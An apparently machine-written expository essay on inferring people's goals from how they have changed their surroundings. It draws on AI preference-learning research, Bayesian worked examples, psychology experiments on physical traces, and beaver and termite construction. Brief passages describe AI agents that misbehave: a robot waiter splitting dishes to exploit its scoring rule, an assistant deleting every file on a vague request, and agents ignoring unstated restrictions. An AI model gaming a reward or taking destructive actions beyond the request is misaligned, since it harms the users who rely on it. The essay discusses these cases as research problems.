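# Inferring human goals from how people have reshaped their environments

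## What a changed environment can say about the people who changed it

People rearrange their surroundings to suit their purposes, and the results often remain after they leave. A guest, an archaeologist or a robot who arrives later can try to infer the purpose from the arrangement. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, imagine a visitor who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. She immediately becomes careful, although she has probably never met this situation before and evolution can hardly have prepared her for it. Lindner and Shah explain that somebody must have put a lot of effort into stacking the cards, and would not have done so without caring about the result. They add in a footnote that even a visitor who likes wrecking things would know that knocking the cards down counts as destruction, so she can infer what somebody else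 wants without choosing to respect it.

The example supports a much broader claim. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) says that when a robot starts work in a place where humans have been acting, that place is already optimised for what humans want. "Partly optimised" would be safer, because most rooms contain dust that nobody asked for, and some of what suits people is not the result of their efforts. The paper gives the example of oxygen, which people strongly prefer the atmosphere to contain, though no human put it there. An observer who looked only at what humans had changed would miss that preference.

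### What instructions leave out

AI developers care about this because people give short instructions that leave out much of what they want. Someone who asks a robot to carry a tray to the kitchen does not add that it should go around the cat. Shah and colleagues write that a designer has to specify what to do and also "the much larger space of what not to do". They compare this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI, in which a description of an action must cover everything the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain that people forget to mention such preferences because there are so many of them and the world satisfies them so regularly that nobody thinks of them.

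Their example is a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves, with a bonus for speed. That rule doesn't stop the robot from tracking dirt onto the furniture or knocking over the wine cabinet in its hurry. These are side effects, changes an agent causes that aren't part of its assigned task. The robot might also split one dish into several smaller ones to collect more points. Looking around the dining room would help the robot avoid the side effects, since somebody has evidently kept the furniture clean and the cabinet upright. It would do little to prevent the robot from splitting dishes, which exploits a fault in the scoring rule.

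Shah and Krasheninnikov object to the simpler remedy of telling the robot to change as little as possible, because this rule also discourages changes people want. If asked for coffee, a robot following this rule might buy a cup, because making one would use up water and alter the state of the coffee maker.

Software agents, which act on files and accounts instead of furniture, face the same gap. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wanted its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user types "clean up my desktop". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, uses the term "background desiderata" for what is missing, and lists these among the things the model should attend to. They are standards that a user might not mention even when asked to spell out their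 final goals. For instance, a programmer probably wants a fix in the programming language the project already uses. Here the surroundings help, because the existing files show which language that is.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much AI agents currently depend on explicit instructions. It tested five models on 48 computer tasks, each in several versions, and recorded whether the agent finished the job and whether it kept to the accompanying restrictions. With everything stated, the agents finished 77.0% of runs and kept to the restrictions in 98.7%. When the instructions left out the restrictions, the agents finished 77.5% of runs but complied in only 4.7%, and no run did both. The agents seldom asked questions, and Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the ones they did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%. Some of the restrictions may have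 been impossible to guess, so the 4.7% does not measure how well the agents inferred rules from their surroundings.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) comes closer to measuring that, using 205 scenarios in which an agent could discover an unstated requirement by looking. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup, and an agent can check for both before it deletes anything. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The set includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, and stronger models have come out since, so the result doesn't measure how often today's agents fail in ordinary use, but it does show that the tested models often did not act on evidence they could have found.

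### From a trace to a goal

Several different things can leave the same mark on a room, so the terms for them need to be distinct. A trace is a lasting physical or digital change left by someone's action, whether or not they meant to leave it, such as a coffee ring on a table. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. For example, someone who sets an alarm for six is acting to be awake early. A preference is a person's ranking of one state of affairs above another, and it need not lead to any action. For example, an airline passenger can prefer a window seat but sit in an aisle seat without asking to move.

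A structure's function is what it does that explains why it exists or persists. Washbasins have a small hole near the rim to let water out before they overflow, though most owners have never thought about it. A function need not match any agent's goal, which matters a lot for what animals build. Biologists call an environment a constructed niche when organisms have altered it in ways that affect their own or their descendants' lives. The term covers both burrows and cities, whatever their builders intended.

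Other terms name things that can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. A by-product is a change that an activity causes but that nobody intended and no process selected for, such as sawdust under a workbench. A legacy structure is one that remains after the reason for making it has gone, such as a telephone socket in the hall of a household that owns only mobile phones. A constraint is a limit on what the maker could do, such as a law, a cost, a physical barrier or another person's force. If a tenant leans her pictures against the wall because her lease forbids nails, a visitor who doesn't know about the lease may well conclude that she likes them there.

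*Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) breaks the inference into three steps: detecting that an agent was present, determining what the agent did, and explaining why. The paper begins with a vulture's wing bone found in a German cave in 2008. It had a V-shaped notch at one end and evenly rounded holes along its length. Weather could hardly have shaped it this way, so a person must have worked on it. That person had cut the holes at particular places. A replica suggested why, because it produced recognisable musical notes when a player blew through one end and covered different holes. The bone was apparently a flute, about 40,000 years old.

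Any of the steps can fail while the others succeed. Order usually points to an agent, but waves also sort pebbles by size, and as Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note, people stop inferring an agent once a natural force can account for the order. Reconstruction can fail because different histories can leave the same traces, a problem called equifinality. An empty biscuit tin could mean that one guest ate all the biscuits or that six guests shared them. An observer can also get the first two steps right and the last one wrong. The tenant's visitor knows that the tenant leaned the pictures against the wall but mistakenly thinks she did so because she likes them there.

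Each step of the inference is easy with the house of cards. Only a person could have built it, there are few ways to build one, and it is hard to think of a reason for building it other than wanting it to stand. The example is persuasive, but it makes inferring goals look easier than it usually is, because most of what people leave behind is more like the biscuit tin.

### An intact vase, with numbers

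Bayes' rule gives the inference an exact form. In words: the probability of a goal, after the observer has seen the state of the room, is proportional to the probability she gave that goal beforehand, multiplied by the probability that the goal would have led to this state. In symbols, with g for the goal and s for the state,

P(g | s) = P(s | g) × P(g) / Σ [P(s | g′) × P(g′)]

where the sum runs over every goal g′ that the observer considers, g included. P(g) is the prior, P(s | g) the likelihood and P(g | s) the posterior.

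Shah and colleagues' recurring example is a room with a vase in it and a person named Alice who walks through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she does not care about the vase, she breaks it with probability 0.2 on each crossing. If she cares, she takes more trouble and the figure is 0.01. Treating the crossings as independent, the chance of finding the vase intact afterwards is

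- 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 if she does not care, and
- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 if she does.

An observer who began with even odds now has

P(cares | intact) = (0.904 × 0.5) / (0.904 × 0.5 + 0.107 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89.

So she can be about 89% sure that Alice cares, without having seen Alice do anything. A third hypothesis, that Alice wanted the vase broken, is very unlikely even without a calculation, because Alice had ten chances to break it and didn't.

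After a single crossing, the same reasoning gives only 55%, and after twenty it gives nearly 99%. The longer a fragile thing has survived among people, the better the evidence that they were looking after it. The result also depends on the prior. An observer who began by thinking that only one person in ten cares about vases would end up at 48% after ten crossings. She also has to know the dynamics, the rules by which the world changes with or without anyone acting on it. If vases never broke, or mended themselves overnight, an intact one would not be evidence that people cared about it.

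If the vase is instead on a shelf in a corner that none of Alice's paths go near, it survives ten crossings with probability 1 whether or not she cares about it. The observer's estimate that Alice cares therefore stays at 50%. Even if Alice treasures the vase above everything else she owns, finding it intact is no evidence of that. Shah and colleagues built a similar room to test their algorithm, RLSP, which learned almost nothing about the vase.

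The state of an environment is evidence of a goal only to the extent that it would have been different under another goal. Lindner and Shah point out that the carpet in Alice's room looks the same whatever she thinks of carpets, so an observer learns nothing from it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a carpet that would show wear if people walked on it, beside a paved path to the same destination. If that carpet is pristine, people must have been taking the path, and a robot should probably do the same.

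As a rule of thumb, things that took effort are good evidence of people's goals, because they come about under very few goals. For example, someone has to line up shoes by the front door, to take another of Jeon and colleagues' examples. Dust is weaker evidence because it settles on a vase under almost any goal Alice might have. A thick layer still counts against a strong wish for clean vases, since someone with that wish would have wiped it off, so Shah and Krasheninnikov go slightly too far in concluding that dust implies no preference between dusty and clean vases.

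### Rewards and imperfect choices

To automate this inference, researchers represent an agent's goals as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state. In simpler systems, the number depends only on features, which are properties of the state that the designer has chosen, such as how many vases are broken. If Alice cares about something that isn't among the features, these systems can't discover it, however much evidence they have.

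Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL normally works from demonstrations, which record what a person did at each moment, but a room that people have changed shows only the state they left it in.

People also make mistakes, so the observer needs a model of imperfect choice. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better actions more often, with probability rising exponentially in their expected value. Jeon and colleagues' formula, in its simplest form, is

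P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β × r(c)),

where C is the set of options open to the person, r(c) is the reward that option c leads to, and β measures how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 she chooses at random. At β = 1 she is about 7.4 times as likely to take an option worth two points more than another, and as β grows very large she always takes the best.

C is the awkward term because an observer rarely sees the options a person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. For example, the tenant's choice to lean pictures against the wall looks like a matter of taste only to someone who thinks nails were allowed. Beliefs cause similar trouble. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) notes that a few observed actions often fail to single out one set of preferences, because false beliefs and biases would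 explain them too. Suppose Alice steps around the vase because she wrongly takes it for a valuable antique. The vase still survives her ten crossings, but a robot that concludes she is fond of it will guard something she would happily throw away if she knew what it was worth.

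## How people read crumbs, drawers and rooms

People make inferences like the one about Alice's vase every day without calculating anything. Psychologists have tested how closely these guesses follow Bayes' rule. Many of their experiments use simple scenes so that a computer can work out how strongly the evidence supports each explanation.

### Crumbs on a floor plan

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (2022), Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed people floor plans of rooms seven squares by seven. Three corners, marked A, B and C, were a visitor's possible destinations. Each room had up to three doors, and some had inner walls. The only sign of the visitor was a pile of cookie crumbs.

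In the first experiment, 40 participants judged 23 of these rooms. They used sliders to rate how likely each corner was to be the visitor's destination and, in rooms with more than one door, how likely the visitor was to have used each one. They were told that the visitor was equally likely to enter by any door and had gone directly to one corner. In some rooms, participants could infer only one of the two from the crumbs. For example, the crumbs might lie where visitors from either door would pass on the way to corner C, but where no one heading for another corner would walk.

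The researchers compared these ratings with a computer model of what they call event reconstruction. The idea is that an observer first works out which paths the visitor could have taken, and those paths then show where the visitor came from and was going. With d for the door, g for the goal, s for the scene and t for a path, the model is

p(d, g | s) ∝ p(d, g) × Σ [p(s | t) × p(t | d, g)]

where the sum runs over all possible paths. This is the same rule as for the vase, except that the likelihood now has two parts. The term p(t | d, g) is the chance that someone with that door and goal would take path t. It comes from a planner, a program that looks for efficient routes when every step costs one point. The imagined visitor is Boltzmann-rational but very reliable, and picks a move worth one point less than the best about 800 times less often. If two moves are equally good, either is equally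 likely. The other term, p(s | t), is the chance that path t would leave these crumbs. The model assumes that the crumbs could have fallen anywhere along the path with equal probability, so this term is 1 divided by the path's length if the crumbs lie on the path, and 0 if they don't.

An invented example shows how the parts combine. Suppose the only door is at the left end of the bottom row. From the door, goal A is four squares to the right, goal B is four squares to the right and three up, and the crumbs are two squares to the right.

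- A visitor heading for A must cross the crumbs' square. The path covers five squares, counting both ends, so the likelihood is 1 × 1/5 = 0.2.
- A visitor heading for B crosses that square only if the first two moves are both along the row, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The path covers eight squares, so the likelihood is 0.25 × 1/8 ≈ 0.031.

If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.031), or about 86%. B is less likely both because many routes to it don't pass the crumbs and because a longer walk has more places to drop them.

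Lopez-Brau and colleagues fixed the model's predictions before they collected any data. The predictions correlated with participants' average ratings at r = 0.94 overall, 0.95 for goals and 0.92 for doors, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. Participants also tended to be unsure about the same rooms for which the model's predictions were uncertain. People's uncertainty is harder for a model to match than their first choices.

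Participants might have reached similar answers by a shortcut, such as choosing the corner nearest the crumbs. To check, the researchers trained a statistical model on surface cues: the distance from the crumbs to each corner, their average distance from the doors, and the number of doors. Although this model was trained on participants' answers to the other rooms, it reached a correlation of only 0.49 for goals. The comparison puts it at a slight disadvantage, because it was trained only on which corner people favoured most in each room but tested on how well it matched their confidence. Still, the gap is large, and the reconstruction model was not trained on participants' answers.

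A second version, with 160 participants, added nine marks showing which doors or corners the visitor had used on nine earlier visits. The model included these in its prior, and its inferences correlated with people's ratings at 0.91, so people seem to combine what they know about a person's habits with what they find on the floor.

The researchers then asked 40 people to draw the visitor's path. The model explained these drawings far better than a baseline that wandered at random without doubling back, though almost any model of purposeful walking would beat that baseline. A more informative result is that the proportions of drawn paths starting at each door and ending at each corner correlated at 0.89 with the ratings in the first experiment.

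In the last experiment, another 40 people saw 15 rooms with two piles of crumbs and judged whether one visitor or two had been there. One visitor would have needed a sensible path through both piles, whereas two visitors could each have left one. The correlation with people's answers fell to 0.76 for the model and was 0.19 for the surface-cue model. The first figure is imprecise because there were so few rooms (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). People's answers differed most from the model's in rooms where one answer was only somewhat more likely.

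These results are good evidence that people can reason from a trace to an action and from the action to a goal. However, the task gave participants a lot of help. They knew that someone had been in the room and hadn't wandered, and they had a complete list of possible goals, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. The goals were also only destinations, so a participant could correctly choose corner C without learning why anyone would want to go there.

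Knowing how agents behave may not be enough to read their traces. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for different predators, but Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite field research in which the monkeys failed to treat a python's tracks as a sign that a python was nearby. They also ignored a gazelle carcass in a tree, where leopards usually drag their prey. Even monkeys that have seen the predator and its traces together seem to miss the connection. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that reading traces also requires an ability to combine social and physical knowledge.

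### What a searcher knew

Open drawers can reveal what someone believed as well as what they wanted. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020) showed 35 four- to six-year-olds pairs of pictures of a dresser with different drawers open. The children had to choose the picture that fitted a particular person. One person knew exactly where an object was, another knew roughly, and a third had no idea. A fourth didn't know at first but then remembered, and a fifth was playing rather than searching.

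Four of these five people have the same goal, to find the object, and differ only in what they know. Someone who knows where it is needs to open only one drawer, but someone with no idea may open them all. *The Signature of All Things* reports that the children's pattern of answers resembled the predictions of a Bayesian model, including which choices were less clear-cut. So children of this age can take some account of beliefs when they explain a trace. An observer who ignored beliefs might decide that a person who left six drawers open wanted something from each.

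Lopez-Brau and colleagues give a similar example with burglars. The only thing missing is a valuable object from a closet, but drawers and cabinets all over the house are open. An observer can work out that the thieves went round opening things by thinking only about efficient movement. By also thinking about the thieves' beliefs, the observer can see that they knew the object was in the house but did not know where.

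Missing traces can be informative too. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found in *What happened here?* that when children interpret an absence of evidence, they consider how hard the evidence would have been to hide. An upside-down cup full of rice is hard to lift and put back without spilling grains, but a cup holding a few large stones is easy. A clean table therefore suggests that nobody has touched the cup of rice, but is only weak evidence that nobody has touched the cup of stones. The same reasoning explains why a vase in Alice's path was informative and a vase in an unused corner was not.

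### When order needs no agent

When people see a tidy arrangement, they usually think a person was involved, and psychologists have disagreed about why. People may simply associate order with other people because they have so often seen them stack and sort things. Or they may infer that a person was involved because nothing else seems to explain the order, in which case a good physical explanation should stop them from making that inference.

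Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, separated these accounts using staircases that worked as xylophones. Sixty adults learned which note each stair played. They then heard a short tune while a curtain hid the stairs, and judged whether a billiard ball or a cartoon character called Fred had come out of a pipe at the top. A ball rolling down one staircase would play a descending scale, but the other staircase had its stairs out of order, so a rolling ball would play a jumble. Ratings ran from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

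| Tune | Stairs in order | Stairs out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | +1.07 |
| Scrambled notes | +1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | +0.82 | +0.87 |

People attributed the same descending scale to the ball on the orderly staircase and to Fred on the other. On the orderly staircase, they took scrambled notes as evidence for Fred, since a rolling ball could not have produced them. Orderliness had no detectable effect of its own. A ball could not have played an ascending scale on that staircase either, and people were no more inclined to credit Fred with the ascending scale than with the scrambled notes.

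One cell of the table is less certain because the paper lists the scrambled notes in the reverse of the order a ball would play them on the disordered stairs. Either the list contains a mistake or listeners noticed only that the tune was jumbled. The result for the descending scale is unaffected.

Participants in this study had only two causes to choose from. In *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues (2021) proposed a more general test, in which a physics simulator estimates how likely a scene is to arise naturally. A stack of rocks in the woods would get a very low probability. People also look for signs of human clumsiness. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe visual search experiments in which people spotted block towers with small, humanlike errors faster than perfectly aligned ones.

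### Suspiciously similar train tracks

A person who clearly made something may still have taken the design from someone else. In *Intuitive archeology* (Schachner, Brady and colleagues, 2018), 48 students looked at pairs of toy train tracks, each track connecting two houses on a grid, and judged whether one builder had copied the other or both had worked independently.

Participants said "copied" for 66% of identical pairs of tracks and 4.5% of pairs with major differences. Among identical pairs, they said "copied" 84% of the time when both tracks took the same long detour, but only 32% of the time when both took the shortest possible route.

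Bayes' rule explains the difference. The researchers gave their model a prior that one builder in ten copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copier reproduces the track nine times in ten, while an independent builder chooses the short route half the time and one particular detour once in a thousand. The probability of copying is then 17% if both tracks take the short route and 99% if both take that detour.

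People gave fewer "copied" answers for the same winding track when a barrier made it the best available route. The share fell from 83% on an open grid, where the track looked inefficient, to 56% with the barrier. Beliefs about the builders' aims also mattered. For identical short tracks, 46% of answers were "copied" when people believed the builders were just having fun, compared with 8% when they believed the builders were trying to make the train arrive quickly. The Bayesian model accounted for 93% of the variation in people's answers across the pairs, compared with 69% for a model that used only visual similarity.

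Children reason in much the same way. In *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*, Pesowski, Quy and colleagues (2020) gave the train-track task to 52 children aged seven to nine. The children said "copied" for 67% of the inefficient designs and 33% of the efficient ones. In a second experiment, 160 four- and five-year-olds each made a tool to press a button inside a puzzle box by choosing one of ten rods. A Cookie Monster puppet then made an identical tool. When any rod would have fitted the box, 69% of the children said the puppet had copied, compared with 40% when only the star-shaped rod fitted.

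Copying reduces how much evidence people's arrangements give about their preferences. Ten neighbours might all keep their plates on the same awkward high shelf because nine of them copied the first, perhaps without considering whether it suited them. Their ten kitchens may then be little more evidence of a preference for the high shelf than one kitchen would be.

### What a bedroom reveals about its occupant

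Real rooms hold the results of thousands of actions, too many for anyone to reconstruct, so observers often judge the occupant's character instead. In *A room with a cue*, Gosling and colleagues (2002) asked people to rate the occupants of offices and bedrooms from the rooms alone, then compared these ratings with those from the occupants themselves and from people who knew them. Independent observers formed similar impressions, though the findings varied somewhat by trait and between offices and bedrooms.

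Observers can agree and still be wrong, since they may all rely on the same misleading cue. Researchers therefore separate cue utilisation, which is how observers use a feature of the room, from cue validity, which is whether the feature goes with the trait. For example, observers might all take a bright rug as a sign of a cheerful owner, but the rug has no validity as a cue if gloomy people buy bright rugs just as often. Schachner and colleagues, citing this research, write that people judge owners' traits and interests from their possessions quickly and accurately.

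Some of these judgments rest on stereotypes. Lopez-Brau and colleagues point out that observers use them to infer someone's disposition when a scene gives enough context, and that event reconstruction doesn't cover this. For instance, a visitor who guesses from the posters that a bedroom belongs to a teenage boy may assume he is messy because she thinks teenage boys are. She may be right, but she would assume this even if his floor were clear.

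A trait is also a poor substitute for a goal, because it describes only what a person tends to do. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that people can see a messy room and call its owner disorganised without working out any particular action. That description could be equally accurate for someone who hates the mess and would be delighted if a robot cleared it up, and for someone who knows where everything is and would be furious. Even a correct personality rating wouldn't help determine whether the robot should tidy the room.

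### Machines that reconstruct events

AI researchers have a task for reconstructing unseen events, called visual abductive reasoning, in which a system looks for the most likely explanation of an incomplete scene. *AbductiveMLLM* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wet street beside a dry roof. Rain would have wet both, so a water truck has probably driven past. In the paper's version of the task, a system is given a series of video clips with one event missing and has to describe that event.

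The system first captions the visible clips. A language model without access to the video uses the captions to generate many possible missing events. A second component scores each one against the video, and a model that handles both images and text uses the best ones to write the final explanation. During training, an image generator also produces images of the missing event, which steers the explanations towards things that could plausibly have happened on screen. The system outperformed earlier ones on the standard benchmarks.

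In the crumb experiments, Lopez-Brau and colleagues gave participants three possible goals. Chang and colleagues instead use a language model to list possible explanations. If the model omits the true explanation, the later stages have no good candidate.

Chang and colleagues also write that general-purpose models are worse than people at this kind of reasoning, but they rely on studies from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. A robot entering a room faces a somewhat different problem, because it sees the aftermath without the earlier clips. BiGED, a 2025 system that Chang and colleagues describe, is closer to the robot's situation because it uses a single indoor photograph to predict what people did before it was taken. The correct answer in the video task describes an event, so a system could correctly report that somebody moved a chair to the window without identifying whether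 she wanted the light, the view or a clear patch of floor.

### Objects meant to be seen

People know that others read their surroundings, and they arrange things accordingly. For example, people leave a coat over a chair to show that the seat is taken. The dissertation *The Social Representation of the Physical World* gives this example along with traffic cones and the belt barriers at airports. Most such objects are easy to move or step around, but Jara-Ettinger and Schachner explain that they work because people infer that somebody put them there to communicate. Once people work out what such an object means, they can remember it and skip the reasoning next time.

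An object like this is unusually good evidence for a robot, because its owner chose it to make a wish clear, but it can be hard to recognise. If a robot mistakes the coat for a stray garment and hangs it in the wardrobe, the seat no longer looks taken, and the coat's owner may come back to find someone sitting there.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner write that people also display objects in homes and offices to show their identity, and buy luxury goods partly to send messages to others. This complicates the room studies, because a person who thinks of herself as adventurous may decorate to match. Strangers who rate her as adventurous will then agree with her own rating, whether or not she is adventurous.

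Suppose a woman keeps a row of Russian novels where visitors will see them. She may love Russian novels, or she may want her guests to think she does. In either case, a robot can safely conclude that she wants the books to stay where they are. If it has to choose her a birthday present, it should first check whether anyone has opened them, because that would help show which explanation is right.

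## Beaver dams and termite mounds

Nobody supposes that a termite about a centimetre long has a plan for a two-metre mound, even though the mound can look more deliberate than a house of cards. Biologists therefore explain what animals build without assuming that the animals wanted the result. A dam or a mound can have a clear function even if its maker had another goal or none.

### Adaptations and by-products

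An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as the length of its legs. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that some of these traits lie outside the body. If beavers with slightly different genes build slightly different dams, and the better dams help their builders leave more offspring, then natural selection acts on dams much as it acts on teeth. Dawkins counted both the dam and the lake behind it as part of the beaver's phenotype. A structure counts only if genetic differences between builders produce differences in the structure, and those differences affect how well the genes spread. A beaver's footprint is a by-product, because its shape depends on genes for feet but the print does nothing to spread those genes.

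In *Niche Construction* (2003), John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman considered a wider range of changes, asking how organisms that alter their surroundings also alter the natural selection acting on themselves and their descendants. By-products can alter selection too. *Niche Construction Theory and Human Architecture* (Odling-Smee and Turner, 2012) explains that some changes to the non-living environment merely result from organisms' metabolism and activities, whereas artefacts may be extended phenotypes that serve the builder's needs.

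The overview *Niche construction in the human sciences* gives a human example of a by-product. In parts of West Africa, farmers cleared land to grow yams, and rain collected in puddles there. Mosquitoes bred in the puddles and spread malaria, favouring people with a gene variant that protects against it but can also cause sickle cell anaemia. The puddles were part of a constructed niche and affected human evolution, but they are a very poor guide to what the farmers wanted.

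Dawkins suggested in a 2004 article that biologists should keep the term "niche construction" for changes that selection has shaped to benefit the builder, and call the rest "niche changing". Defenders of the broader term reply that a by-product can affect later generations as strongly as an adaptation can. Both sides can agree that a beaver's dam is an adaptation and that by-products such as puddles are not, but they disagree about how much attention evolutionary theory should give the by-products. For anyone trying to work out what a structure is for, Dawkins's distinction matters more, because by-products have no function to discover.

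### Beavers and running water

*Exploring the dynamics of flow attenuation at a beaver dam sequence* lists four benefits of the deep water behind a beaver dam. The water covers the entrances to the burrow or lodge, which helps keep predators out. Beavers can swim to their food instead of walking, they can store branches underwater, and the pond is less likely to freeze. An observer might naturally conclude from these benefits that a beaver builds a dam because it wants a pond.

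The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found reasons to doubt this. According to Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver*, Wilsson raised young beavers apart from their parents and released them in running water, where they built dams using their parents' techniques. In still water, or water slow enough to be silent, they burrowed into the mud and built nothing. When a nearby speaker played the sound of water running over rocks, they started building on top of the speaker, though the result was usually not a dam.

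Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* reports that they did this even on a dry concrete floor. Wilsson also gave them a transparent pipe that silently let water out through their dam, and a speaker that played the sound of running water. The beavers covered the speaker and left the pipe alone. P. B. Richard, who also played recordings to beavers, concluded that they have an inborn building mechanism and that sound does much to trigger and steer it.

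In an ordinary stream, a beaver that wanted a pond and a beaver that only wanted to stop the noise of running water would both build a dam and end up with a pond. The dam is little evidence for one goal over the other. A speaker playing the sound of running water on dry concrete distinguishes the two goals, because covering it muffles the noise but cannot make a pond. Reacting to the noise was good enough for the beaver's ancestors, since the sound nearly always came from real running water.

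Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, studied one young beaver in an experimental pond. An animal trying to maintain a pond ought to notice changes in the water level, but the beaver did not respond to them systematically. It did try hard to avoid flowing water. When Hartman separated the flow from its sound, the beaver avoided changes in sound generally, and the sound of flowing water in particular. Żurowski (1992), in *Building activity of beavers*, notes that this beaver fled to a safer den when it heard the recordings and never built anything in response. So the noise may simply alarm beavers, and building may be one of several ways they deal with it.

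Żurowski doubted that the sound of water explains much dam building in the wild. In two Polish lake districts where people had reintroduced beavers, he recorded 27 dams at 17 sites. Only one of these sites had audible flowing water where there was no dam already. The Krutynia river, which was already more than a metre deep, had plenty of noisy spots and several groups of beavers, but he never found them building dams there. On a forest brook, beavers that had used up the winter food around their ponds built more dams a few dozen metres downstream, and the new pools gave them access to fresh trees. Żurowski suggested that the sound of water might instead alert beavers to damage in an existing dam.

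These observations are evidence against sound as the only trigger, although beavers may hear trickles that people cannot. Żurowski also concluded, on weaker evidence, that beavers build mainly for safety. He had good grounds for thinking that dams make beavers safer, but a beaver that simply responded to shallow water or a shortage of nearby food could have built the same dams without being motivated by safety.

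Kennedy, McCreery and colleagues used drones to follow 20 wild beaver colonies in Montana through one season (*Environmental cues influence timing and location of construction activity*). The beavers started clearing trails, which they do before building dams, within a narrow range of stream flow rates. They also cleared trails closer to existing canals than chance would predict. Sound could still explain the timing, because a river sounds different when the snowmelt subsides, as SICB's *Who’s Dam Busy?* points out, but it is harder to explain by sound why the trails were close to canals.

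Kennedy and colleagues add that many generations of beavers, often unrelated, may build and maintain the same network of dams and canals. At one of their three field sites, nine of the ten colonies had dams that survived from earlier seasons. An observer would be wrong to attribute such a network to one family with one plan, even if every dam in it had the same function.

### Changing explanations of termite mounds

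Some termites grow a fungus inside their nests, and both the insects and the fungus need oxygen. A large colony may contain two million termites, yet the tall mound above the nest is mostly empty tunnels. In 1961 the Swiss zoologist Martin Lüscher explained the tunnels as a kind of air conditioning. Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues (2024), in *Climate control in termite mounds*, describe the proposed mechanism, called a thermosiphon:

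1. The termites and their fungus give off heat, up to about 100 watts in a large colony.
2. Warm air rises from the nest through a central shaft.
3. Near the surface it enters narrow channels, where it cools and exchanges gases with the outside air through the porous walls.
4. The cooler, fresher air sinks back to the nest.

The architect Mick Pearce drew on this explanation when he designed the Eastgate Centre, an office and shopping complex that opened in Harare, Zimbabwe, in 1996. At night, fans draw in cool air that chills the building's heavy concrete. By day, the concrete cools the air on its way into the offices, and warm air leaves through tall chimneys. The building stays comfortable without conventional air conditioning. However, the biologist J. Scott Turner and the engineer Rupert Soar argued in *Beyond Biomimicry* (2008) that the mounds Pearce had in mind do not work as he supposed.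 Eastgate's success shows that the design suits a building in Harare, but we can't infer from it what a termite mound is for.

In Namibia, Turner had studied the mounds of *Macrotermes michaelseni*, a termite that nests underground. The nests' temperature closely followed that of the soil a metre down, so the surrounding earth seemed to be keeping it steady. Air moved in more complicated ways than Lüscher's loop could explain, and its movement depended strongly on the wind. Turner proposed that changing wind pressure pushes air to and fro in the surface channels, where it interacts with warm air rising from the nest, much as breathing moves air in and out of a lung. On this view, the mound's function is to exchange gases, and it does little or nothing to control temperature.

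Researchers had mostly inferred the airflow in termite mounds from indirect signs such as temperature and carbon dioxide until *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation* (King, Ocko and Mahadevan, 2017) measured it directly with a purpose-built sensor. A pulse of current warmed the middle of three small beads in a row, and the moving air carried more of the warmth to one neighbour than the other, which gave the direction and speed of the flow. Termites often plaster over a foreign object within ten minutes, so each measurement in a live mound lasted no more than about five minutes.

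King and colleagues measured airflow in 78 flutes, the buttress-like ridges on the outside of a mound, on 25 live mounds of *Odontotermes obesus* in India. Air moved slowly up the flutes during the day and faster down them at night. The thin flutes warm up and cool down more quickly than the massive centre, so they are warmer than the centre by day and cooler by night. Air rises in whichever part is warmer, so the circulation reverses twice a day. Carbon dioxide in one nest climbed to nearly 6% during the day, when the flow was weak, and stayed relatively low through the night.

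King and colleagues tested Lüscher's idea that the colony's heat drives the flow by measuring airflow in an abandoned mound. The airflow still reversed each day in the same way. They also tested the effect of wind by aiming a powerful fan at a mound from just outside, but this did not set off even brief currents inside. The mound's walls are 37–47% air by volume, so gases diffuse through them easily, but the pores are only about five thousandths of a millimetre wide, too narrow for gusts to blow through.

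The experiment shows that the flow does not require the colony's heat, though heat may still contribute to it. At night, air moved much more slowly in the abandoned mound than in the live ones. With only one abandoned mound, the experiment cannot show whether the air was slower because the termites were gone or because the tunnels were unusual. The measurements also come from one species, and nearly all of the mounds were in shady forest.

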